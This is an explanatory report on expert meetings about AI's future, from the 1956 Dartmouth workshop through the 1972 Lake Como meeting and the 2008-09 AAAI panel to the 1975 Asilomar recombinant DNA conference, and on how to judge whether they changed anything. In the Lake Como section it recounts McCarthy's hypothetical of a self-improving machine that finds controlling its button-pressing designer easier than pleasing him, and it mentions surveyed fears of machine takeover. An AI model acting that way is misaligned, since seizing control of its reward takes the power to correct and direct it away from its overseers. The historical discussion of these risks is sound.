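# What expert meetings on the future of AI have actually changed

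## What counts as a convening, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Since the early 1970s, researchers, professional societies, foundations and governments have called experts together to decide what, if anything, to do about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Ten men spent five days on the question at a villa on Lake Como in 1972. Since 2023, governments have held a series of summits on it, attended by ministers and the heads of AI companies. Many organisers in between modelled their meetings on the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The meetings have produced reports, declarations and lists of principles, but it is harder to tell whether they changed anything outside the room.

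People use the word "convening" for everything from staff meetings to major public events, as Sarah Troup Geisenheimer and Zia Khan note in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Consultants at the Monitor Institute reserve it for gatherings where those present are "participants in a collective effort that serves a specific shared purpose", a definition reproduced in a2ru's *The Art and Science of Effective Convening* (2018). This report uses the word in a similar sense, for a meeting or short series of meetings to which organisers invite selected people in order to reach a shared view or recommendation. This excludes standing committees and academic conferences open to anyone with a paper.

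Who calls a meeting largely determines how close its participants are to anyone able to act on their advice. Scientists may call one themselves, usually with money from a foundation or charity, as they did in 1972. A professional society may call one for its members, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did when it set up a panel in 2008. An authority that wants advice may commission one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran its Consensus Development Conferences to get advice on how doctors should use particular treatments. Governments may also meet one another at a summit. These types can overlap. Biologists ran the 1975 conference, for example, but they did so under the US National Academy of Sciences.

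Geisenheimer and Khan think action is more likely when participants can themselves commit to what they recommend, rather than recommending it to people who are absent. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Convening Playbook* (2026) similarly advises inviting the people who will have to use the recommendations and making sure some of them have authority to act. Both pieces of advice are based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement, and both draw on experience at the foundation's conference centre at Bellagio, where the 1972 group met, so they are not independent evidence.

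### From a document to a lasting change

A convening normally ends with an output, such as a report or a declaration. Uptake comes when someone outside the meeting uses that output, for example by writing it into a grant rule, a law or a company policy. The convening has changed something only if people behave differently as a result and keep doing so after attention has moved elsewhere.

A meeting can fail to bring about lasting change at any step along the way. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name, ended without a report. The 1972 group signed a joint conclusion, but it called for no action, according to Powell (2023) in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. NIH presented its consensus recommendations to the whole medical profession. *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* (Sox) reports that researchers checked 11 of them and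 found that doctors followed 6 less than half the time in the year after the conferences. At IBM, the workshop at Dartmouth had an effect that didn't last. An IBM manager who had attended assigned a newly hired physicist to work on a program that proved geometry theorems. The program was running by 1959, but IBM turned against AI that year and didn't change its position until about 1983, according to McCarthy (1987) in *The Dartmouth Conference*.

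The IBM case also shows that the chain is a simplification. People at IBM were acting on an idea that a participant brought back from the meeting, not on a document. Influence of this kind is much harder to trace than a clause in a law.

### Four tests of cause

If a meeting recommends a rule and a government adopts it two years later, the sequence alone shows very little about whether the meeting influenced the government. Four tests of differing strength can help determine this.

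One way to tell whether a meeting influenced a law or funding rule is to compare the wording. If the law or rule repeats an odd phrase from the meeting's text, or an unusual list in the same order, its drafters almost certainly had that text available. Ordinary phrases prove nothing, since many documents call for AI to be safe and beneficial. A lack of shared wording is only weak evidence against influence, because an official may take the idea and rewrite every word.

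Timing is easier to check but provides weaker evidence. The change has to come after the meeting, and after the people who made the change could have heard of the meeting's result. In process tracing, a method for testing causal explanations of a single case, this is a "hoop test". BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes a hoop test as a criterion that an explanation must meet to remain viable. Passing it doesn't prove that the meeting caused the change.

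Testimony is also evidence, and the most useful comes from the minister, grant officer or executive who made the decision. Organisers and guests are weaker witnesses because they did not make it and would like the meeting to have been worthwhile. Even the decision-maker's account may be skewed, since an official might leave out the meeting to take credit for an idea, or mention it to deflect blame for an unpopular decision.

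The last test is whether the change was already under way. Medicine has the best worked examples, because hospitals keep records. Sox describes how Harvey Fineberg reviewed 28 studies that tried to trace the influence of medical research on practice. Fineberg wanted evidence of what doctors did beforehand, that they knew of the result, that the result clearly called for a change, and that events happened in the right order. Only ten of the studies could be judged, and two of those had strong evidence of an effect.

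Investigators at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, then did a similar study of four of the NIH conferences. They used patient records from randomly chosen hospitals to measure compliance in three one-year periods, two before the conference and one that began nine months after it. One recommendation was to test every primary breast tumour for oestrogen receptors. Hospitals did so in 54 percent of cases in the earliest period, 78 percent in the year before the conference and 86 percent in the final period. The conference therefore cannot have caused 24 points of the 32-point rise. Of the four recommendations Sox tabulates, this was the only one for which RAND found a significant increase after the conference compared with the whole period before it. Across all the recommendations, compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before.

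Asking what was already under way partly answers the counterfactual question of what would probably have happened if nobody had met. That question is the hardest to settle, because evidence for the other tests exists in archives or people's memories, but there are no records of what would have happened without the meeting. A trend line can serve as an estimate when thousands of hospitals make the same decision repeatedly, but not when a government makes a decision once. People also tend to call meetings about a subject when worry about it is rising, and the same worry may push governments to act anyway, so a meeting and a policy can coincide without one causing the other.

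Very occasionally, chance cancels a meeting and researchers can study the effect of its absence. In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at less than 48 hours' notice, after it had published the full programme. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared the people on that programme with those at earlier meetings, using a similar conference that did take place as a control. The cancellation cut a person's likelihood of later writing a paper with another participant by 16 percent, and the drop was in partnerships between people at different institutions. The storm also cancelled the job market that ran alongside the talks, which may account for some of the effect. Still, the study is good evidence that meetings create working relationships that would not otherwise exist. It does not show whether meetings change laws,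 and there is no cancelled AI summit to compare with those that took place.

### The Dartmouth workshop, 1956

The most famous convening in AI is a good case on which to try these tests because its participants left unusually candid accounts. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, applied to the Rockefeller Foundation with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for money to run a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four applicants named seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and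 creativity, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a summer. The foundation gave $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered asking for.

The best evidence on who came is Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on notes by her late husband Ray, a participant, and by others who were there. Ray listed 20 people. Between three and about eight of them attended on a given day over roughly eight weeks, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray stayed throughout. Some accounts still give a figure of 47, including an article republished by the International Science Council, which says that 47 people were invited. That number matches a list McCarthy sent Ray afterwards, which also included people who were merely interested in the subject. In August McCarthy asked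 the group about a joint project on chess. Minsky was firmly against it, most of the others were unenthusiastic, and nothing came of it. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written half a century later, McCarthy gave as the main reason that the guests all had research agendas of their own and "weren't much deflected from them".

The Dartmouth workshop failed to meet the goals in its proposal. Its reputation rests instead on the name it gave the field and the network of people who went on to lead it. Dartmouth describes the workshop as the birth of the field on its page *The Research Conference Where AI Began*.

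The name "artificial intelligence" passes the wording test, since nobody has found a use earlier than the proposal. But the four men finished that 17-page proposal almost ten months before anyone arrived, so the phrase would have existed even if the foundation had turned them down. The summer meeting put the phrase into circulation, though it did not become the standard term at once. Two of the guests, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, went on writing about "complex information processing" for years.

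According to *Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of computing in *Communications of the ACM*, the label "artificial intelligence" began as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions win support for their work. McCarthy's example is that when he and Minsky asked Jerry Wiesner at MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. Wiesner's own account would be better evidence, since he was the one who acted, and McCarthy was writing 29 years later without looking at any documents. But McCarthy is so critical of the rest of the summer that his story deserves some weight.

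Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who founded the three leading American centres of AI research, were all at Dartmouth, but much of their work and some of the ties between them predated the meeting. The centres at MIT and Stanford, at least, came afterwards. But McCarthy and Minsky had spent the summer of 1952 together in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, and Newell and Simon had been at work since 1954 and arrived with results from a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy did pick up from them the idea of list processing, which he built into Lisp, long the main programming language of AI. However, Newell and Simon also had a paper on the program in the proceedings of an engineering symposium that September, so he would probably have met the idea within weeks anyway. The best testimony of a changed mind is Minsky's. He later wrote that Ray Solomonoff's scheme for machine learning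 had "completely replaced" his own work on neural networks, though the two were friends before the summer and might have had that conversation without the meeting.

Nilsson (2009), in *Gatherings*, credits three meetings with launching the field: a session on learning machines in Los Angeles in 1955, Dartmouth, and a 1958 symposium in Teddington, England, on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". The Teddington proceedings ran to nearly 1,000 pages, according to History of Information's *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence*. The Los Angeles session is better evidence of what would have happened without Dartmouth, because it came first. McCarthy spoke at Teddington, so Dartmouth may have influenced that meeting. Without Dartmouth, the same people would most likely have built much the same field, perhaps a little later at MIT, under another name. A different name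 could have changed the field's boundaries somewhat, since McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" partly to keep clear of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and of its forceful founder, Norbert Wiener.

### The meetings nobody remembers

The Dartmouth workshop is famous largely because AI later flourished. If the field had withered, few people would have looked for the notebooks. The meetings people remember are mostly the ones that seemed to work, so anyone who studies only those will overrate what meetings can do.

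The 1972 meeting is a useful check on conclusions drawn only from famous meetings. It also had Rockefeller money and eminent guests, including McCarthy, but it was little known until Powell went through the archives for her 2023 study. She found only one mention of it in earlier histories, by Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to come. Forgotten meetings may have had the same features as the famous ones, so we can't tell which features matter by studying only the successes. Fineberg's two out of ten is probably a better guide to what to expect than Dartmouth is. Studying failed meetings helps, but we can only study those that left an archive.

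The main meetings on the future of AI, together with the two that later organisers most often looked back to, are these.

| Year | Place | Convener | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth College, New Hampshire | McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon | 20 over the summer | No report |
| 1972 | Villa Serbelloni, Lake Como | Donald Michie, University of Edinburgh | 10 | Short signed conclusion |
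| 1975 | Asilomar, California | Biologists, under the US National Academy of Sciences | About 140 | Statement on the safe conduct of recombinant DNA research |
| 2008–09 | Asilomar, California | AAAI | About two dozen | Panel report |
| 2015 | San Juan, Puerto Rico | Future of Life Institute, a charity | Several dozen | Open letter and research priorities |
| 2017 | Asilomar, California | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 | 23 principles |
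| 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | UK government | 28 countries and the European Union | Joint declaration |
| 2023 onwards | Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | International Dialogues on AI Safety, led by Chinese and Western scientists | A few dozen at most | Joint statements |
| 2024–26 | Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | Host governments | Delegations from dozens of countries | Declarations; in Seoul, also safety promises from 16 companies |

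## Deciding whether to act: the 1972 Lake Como meeting and the 2008–09 AAAI panel

Leading AI researchers met at Lake Como in 1972, and on an AAAI panel in 2008–09, to consider where their work might lead. Both groups named dangers that people still argue about, but recommended very little. The first group said it was too early to act, and the second said more or less the same. That is a common answer to warnings about a future technology, and often a correct one. Enough time has passed to check whether waiting was reasonable.

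### Villa Serbelloni, June 1972

Donald Michie was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist before he turned to computers. By 1970 he was running a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. That August he began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation about a conference, and it took him almost two years to get one. Powell found from Michie's letters that his plan in April 1971 was entirely about dangers. He expected "some very startling social repercussions" and mentioned unemployment, military risks and damage to people's view of their own intellect. He planned to call the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*.

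By the time the guests arrived on 11 June 1972, the title had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell thinks the change mattered, and it probably did. A discussion of responsibility eventually has to address what researchers ought to do, but a group can forecast implications, good or bad, without doing anything.

To win over the foundation, Michie had sent it a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped him found the Edinburgh department. Gregory thought the most important questions were moral ones. He argued, for example, that nobody could decide whether to have a machine judge by adding up outcomes. He also warned that the worst effects of a technology may come from something nobody notices at the time. Horse-drawn buses, for instance, had led to poor housing in valleys that drained poorly, where residents fell ill. Gregory had moved to Bristol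 by then and did not come to Lake Como.

Nine of the ten participants worked in computing, at universities or at companies such as IBM and Xerox. The exception was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, was there too, but William Olson, who ran the villa, listed her as a "non-conferee" along with the other wives. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

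Michie gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first day and the last, presumably to see whether five days of discussion would change their views. He asked how long it would take, on a scale from five to fifty years, to build machines with roughly the intelligence of an adult human. He also asked whether human culture would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". His reading list included a 1966 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines in which the statistician I. J. Good raised the possibility that humanity would become redundant.

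The best evidence of what the group discussed is an outline by Cordell Green of Stanford, which describes several risks. People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions, or lose control because they no longer understood the systems they relied on. Automated networks running a city might disregard human values. AI might help "political megalomaniacs", or give democracies better ways to watch, persuade and coerce their own citizens. Countries might fall into "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group could not agree on whether people merging with computers into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

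They also had some remedies in mind. Green's outline suggests that the state might control access to large databases. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, added audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

All ten signed a much milder conclusion. In it, they acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, and said only that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

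John McCarthy made the most developed case for waiting. He thought that researchers who knew enough to build human-level AI would also know far more about the effects of different policies, and that the machine itself could help them choose. He thought such a machine might take five hundred years to arrive, or only five. He also saw how a self-improving machine might go wrong. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. But he considered existing work of that kind too primitive to be dangerous. His advice to wait is hard to reconcile with his own range of dates, because five years would have left very little time to choose a policy.

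### Was "too early" an excuse?

While Michie was planning the conference, the Science Research Council, which had helped fund his department, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research in Britain. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, Lighthill approved of factory automation and of computers as an aid to psychology and neurology, but thought that attempts to build intelligent robots had achieved little and doubted whether AI was a valid field. In February 1972, Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Lighthill submitted his report that year, and Powell finds that Michie knew what to expect from it by the time he set the final agenda. The council published the report in 1973, and money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up.

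Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early to speculate, since the group had just spent five days speculating. On her account, its members wanted to put off acting on their speculations, partly because their funding was in danger and partly because they were already confident about what AI would do for society.

Powell is clearly right that they did not find speculation premature, though the phrase "too early to speculate" is weak evidence because she takes it from Margaret Boden, who was wrong about McCarthy's absence. Her claim about funding is harder to establish. The timing fits, since Michie's plan of April 1971 contained only threats, Lighthill's inquiry followed, and Green's later outline balanced threats against benefits. But Powell says only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. Most of the other participants worked in the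 United States or Japan, where Lighthill had no say over grants, although government money for basic research was getting scarcer in America too. Balfour, a banker with no laboratory to protect, also doubted that the time was right.

Michie, who had organised the meeting, kept pursuing the subject afterwards. He asked for £4,000 to study it for two years, even though Balfour had told him that the others showed little interest. He tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or enough participants. By then he was looking outside the field, and he invited an Oxford historian and Shirley Williams, a Labour cabinet minister. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh. These efforts make "disingenuous" a poor description of him, though it may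 describe some of the ten. His difficulty was that the statement his colleagues had signed did not assign any of them a task.

### What researchers expected in the early 1970s

Two surveys from the period show that most researchers did not believe human-level AI was centuries away or harmless. Either belief would have made waiting an easy choice.

Michie gave the Serbelloni questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field and printed some of the results in his *Nature* article. According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, their estimates of the time until human-level AI split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median among the 63 who answered that question at 50 years, longer than in almost every survey since. She cautions that respondents seem to have had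 only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected to wait 35 years might have ticked 50.

Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not explain how he picked the 67, so the exact proportions don't mean much. Still, many people in the field evidently thought a machine takeover was both decades away and a real possibility.

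The other survey, reported in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), covered 21 imagined products. Forty-one AI experts estimated when each product would reach the prototype stage and when it would go on sale, and judged how it might affect society. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group replied, and can then revise their answers.

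The four researchers described the results for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974). The experts expected prototypes of an automatic medical diagnostician by about 1980, a robot tutor nearly as good as a human teacher by the early 1980s, and a typewriter that could take down ordinary speech by the mid-1980s. The tutor and the typewriter were decades late. The team also acknowledged problems with the method. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, some of those who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly, and true experts may have underrated their expertise while novices overrated theirs.

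The experts were far too optimistic about particular products, but the 50-year median for human-level AI, which pointed to 2022, holds up much better. No one in 1972 could have determined from either survey when to act. A policy that depended on getting the date right, whether to regulate immediately or to wait, had little evidence to support it.

The Delphi team also made a suggestion that did not depend on predicting a date. They asked who would decide whether a designer could release an autonomous machine onto city streets, and proposed a review board like those that handle safety and ethics in medicine. AI researchers would sit on the board, with legal and political advisers as needed, and it could recommend legislation and set standards. Michie knew their work and made the 1973 paper the only preliminary reading for his Edinburgh course.

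### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs.

AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines and to consider whether researchers should have guidelines or policies to constrain how such machines behave. It cited Good again, this time for his idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

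Horvitz and Selman published the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in August 2009. One of the panel's three subgroups, on pace, concerns and control, dealt with the most dramatic possibilities. The panel as a whole doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were, explain why they felt comfortable, and direct attention to nearer problems.

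But the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible variants, because such technical work would help show how likely one was. This seems inconsistent with the advice on outreach, since researchers who still had to work out the probability could not assure the public that it was low. Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for the scientists' comfort but don't explain it. They come closest when they remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

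The subgroup on shorter-term challenges was more concrete. It recommended research on using AI to protect privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on getting systems to explain their reasoning and how uncertain they were. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period before attacking. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted security research to start before there was evidence of one. The panel therefore had no general objection to acting before a danger appeared.

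A third subgroup took up legal and ethical questions. It asked who should pay when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw, and what happens to people who deal with machines that seem to care about them but don't. It wanted to bring in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, much as Olson had wanted in 1972.

The AAAI panel offers a small parallel to Michie's change of title. On AAAI's web page, the first subgroup's name includes the word "Guidelines", and the subgroup on shorter-term challenges is called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". Neither phrase appears in the interim report. That may just be editing, but the report also contains no guidelines and no view on whether the field should have any.

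Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its association with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, but were careful to limit the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium, under pressure from fast-moving experiments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Some panellists thought any urgency was in the minds of people outside the field.

The attempt at reassurance did not go well. The panel presented its highlights on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI (2009), a leading international AI conference. The *New York Times* headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* said that a growing number of scientists thought readers should be quaking in their boots. The choice of Asilomar can't have helped, because outsiders will reasonably suppose that scientists are worried when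 they gather by invitation at a place known for a debate about dangerous research.

### The missing final report

The final report promised in the interim one seems never to have appeared. Horvitz and Selman reprinted the interim text in a 2012 book, again as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, and the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel offered only the chairs' report and the slides from the July 2009 session. A later presidential panel did publish a full report. Its 24 researchers began work in the summer of 2024 and had published their report, on 17 topics, by March 2025, according to Robohub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Members of that panel then began a series of public video discussions, starting with artificial general intelligence, and Horvitz was one of the speakers, according to AIhub's *AAAI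 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

The 2008–09 AAAI panel had one large consequence, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had meant the panel as a "largely field-internal reflection", but its findings and the response to them led him to set up the study.

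The 2012 reprint also came with two replies. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of a singularity, was fairly friendly and agreed on the importance of collaboration between people and machines. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, was more critical. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at having had no breakthrough, and wrote that dismissing scenarios of human-level AI could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and one of the approaches he pointed to was "deep machine learning", which uses many-layered systems loosely modelled on the brain.

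Selman's account of the mood changed within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panellists had found them alarmist. Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machines at last starting to see and hear, which let researchers apply decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. These abilities came from neural networks, a 1980s idea that needed vastly more data and computing power and that many researchers had given up on. The slides are one participant's impression and include no survey, but Selman had co-chaired the panel and had no obvious reason to make its judgement look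 short-lived.

### Testing the argument

Both groups are easier to defend than they seem in hindsight. Nobody was waiting for either of them to make a decision. The biologists of 1975 could stop or contain particular experiments. As Selman points out, those experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, which physical containment largely addressed. No AI system of 1972 or 2009 posed a comparable hazard, and suspending AI experiments would not have made anyone safer. Selman also thought it would be hard to restrict general-purpose techniques such as face recognition, which have many ordinary uses.

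Rules written in 1972 would probably also have been designed for the wrong kind of AI. Most leading researchers were then writing programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and Powell notes that the harms they foresaw eventually came from neural networks, which they had not considered. Delay can also do harm, and Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that slow adoption of AI in areas such as healthcare and transport was causing deaths, and that such missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

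All this is a good defence against the charge that they should have stopped or regulated research, but a much weaker excuse for their lack of preparation. Cheap options were already under discussion in 1972: Michie's £4,000 study, audits of important programs, and the inclusion of a few social scientists. The Delphi team's review board was proposed soon afterwards. None of these depended on knowing when human-level AI would arrive or how it would work. They may not have done much good. A review board founded in 1974 would have had few robots to review for decades, and it might well have closed or become a formality. The small continuing study is easier to defend, since it would have cost little even if it had achieved nothing.

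The 2009 panel recommended preparation, and most of its recommendations still look sensible. But the interim report does not specify who should do the work, who should pay for it, or when somebody should check on it. The advice to reassure the public was worse, because it did nothing for safety and committed the field to a confident position that many researchers were abandoning five years later.

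Many of the concerns on the two lists have since come true in some form. Powell notes that courts now use algorithms to predict whether offenders will reoffend, which is a step towards Gregory's machine judge. She adds that systems nobody can interpret have prompted research on explaining them, and that cut-throat competition in AI is a live controversy. By 2014 Horvitz could cite reports that US political campaigns had used machine learning to influence voters. Criminals now use AI to write malicious code, and many people talk daily to chatbots that express feelings, both of which were concerns in 2009. City networks have not acted against their residents, and there has been no takeover or large-scale loss of control. The question of an intelligence explosion is still open.

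This is a good record, but it slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. "Loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" is so broad that something was almost bound to fit it eventually. A correct forecast of a harm is also of little use without some idea of when to respond.

Both groups thought it was too early to act, but neither said what would show that the time had come. The 1972 statement said only that machine intelligence had to develop to a "significant degree". Michie could have been more specific, because he had already listed seven abilities that a working model of an intelligent system would need, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures. He had also proposed such a model as a test of whether full-scale AI was feasible. By February 1973 he could report that each of the seven existed in one experimental program or another,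 but he did not connect the list to when his colleagues should meet again. The 2009 panel could have said that it would reconsider once machines could reliably recognise objects and speech, which Selman identified as the turning point only after it had happened.

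## Attaching rules to research funding: the 1975 recombinant DNA conference

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 had a narrower task than the AI researchers who later met there. They had to decide which of a known set of experiments could go ahead, and with what precautions. Some had put important experiments on hold while they waited. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, already had a committee to write rules. In June 1976 the NIH made a stricter version of the biologists' recommendations a condition of its grants.

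### The technique and the hazard

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their chromosome. A biologist can take out a plasmid, cut it open with an enzyme, and mix it with similarly cut fragments of DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a virus. Some of the fragments join the loops. The biologist then puts the altered loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA every time they divide. The foreign part amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

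Biologists feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in a dish, into *E. coli*. If such bacteria had settled in somebody's gut, they might have spread cancer-causing genes from person to person. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged Berg to drop it, and he did so early in 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Other biologists worried about bacteria that made toxins or resisted antibiotics.

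All of this was speculation, and there was some reason to think escaped bacteria would die out. Extra DNA is usually a burden, so a bacterium carrying it should grow more slowly than its wild competitors. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives a calculation for a new strain that starts as 90 percent of a population and grows 10 percent more slowly than the natural strain. The new strain falls to one in a million bacteria after 207 generations, which takes less than nine days if the bacteria divide every hour. The argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance may.

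### The 1974 moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting, about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA. Another participant remarked that they could now "put together any DNAs we want to". The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour to discuss the subject on the last morning, when many people had already left. Those still there agreed to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up an expert panel. Singer and Söll then consulted everyone who had attended. Most wanted to send the letter, but Peterson reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish it in *Science*.

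The Academy asked Berg to recruit a committee, and eight scientists met for a day at MIT in April 1974. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. The signatories wanted the halt to last until biologists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. They advised care, but no halt, for a larger class of experiments with animal DNA. They also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

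Some of the eight thought a moratorium would infringe scientists' freedom to choose experiments, and the committee kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI, that everyone complied. Nobody enforced the halt, so a breach might have gone unnoticed, but no one seems to have reported one. One company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a printed notice forbidding their use in the deferred experiments.

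British officials went further. Smallpox virus from a London laboratory had killed two people in 1973, and the public was still nervous. Before the Asilomar conference began, the Medical Research Council, which funds much of British biology, effectively banned the experiments named in the letter, and a working party under Lord Ashby began to assess the risks. In the United States, NIH also acted before the conference, setting up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974.

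### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Between 133 and a little over 140 scientists attended, depending on the count, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Critics have faulted the organisers for keeping biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda.

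Three working groups had prepared proposals. The group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes and wanted to ban the most dangerous. The group on animal viruses suggested using rules that the National Cancer Institute already applied to tumour viruses, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted more data before anyone did any recombinant work. In the general debate, some participants would not call any experiment hazardous because they feared this would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless.

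Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Participants could then argue about particular experiments instead of whether to allow the whole field. Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council suggested breeding bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on airlocks and careful staff. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how scientists might be liable if their experiments hurt anyone. Grace finds wide agreement that his talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day.

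The organisers had planned to issue those recommendations in their own name, because they doubted the participants would agree on anything. The participants insisted on a vote and overwhelmingly backed the text. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it, as did James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the plasmid technique. Watson and Cohen had signed the 1974 letter, but Watson had changed his mind soon afterwards.

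The case against precautions was partly about cost. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would leave money for fewer grants and delay the control of cancer, so that "it behooves us to accept some risk" (quoted in the 2025 history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Black had a point, because if a hazard turns out not to exist, precautions against it use up money and time and bring at most side benefits.

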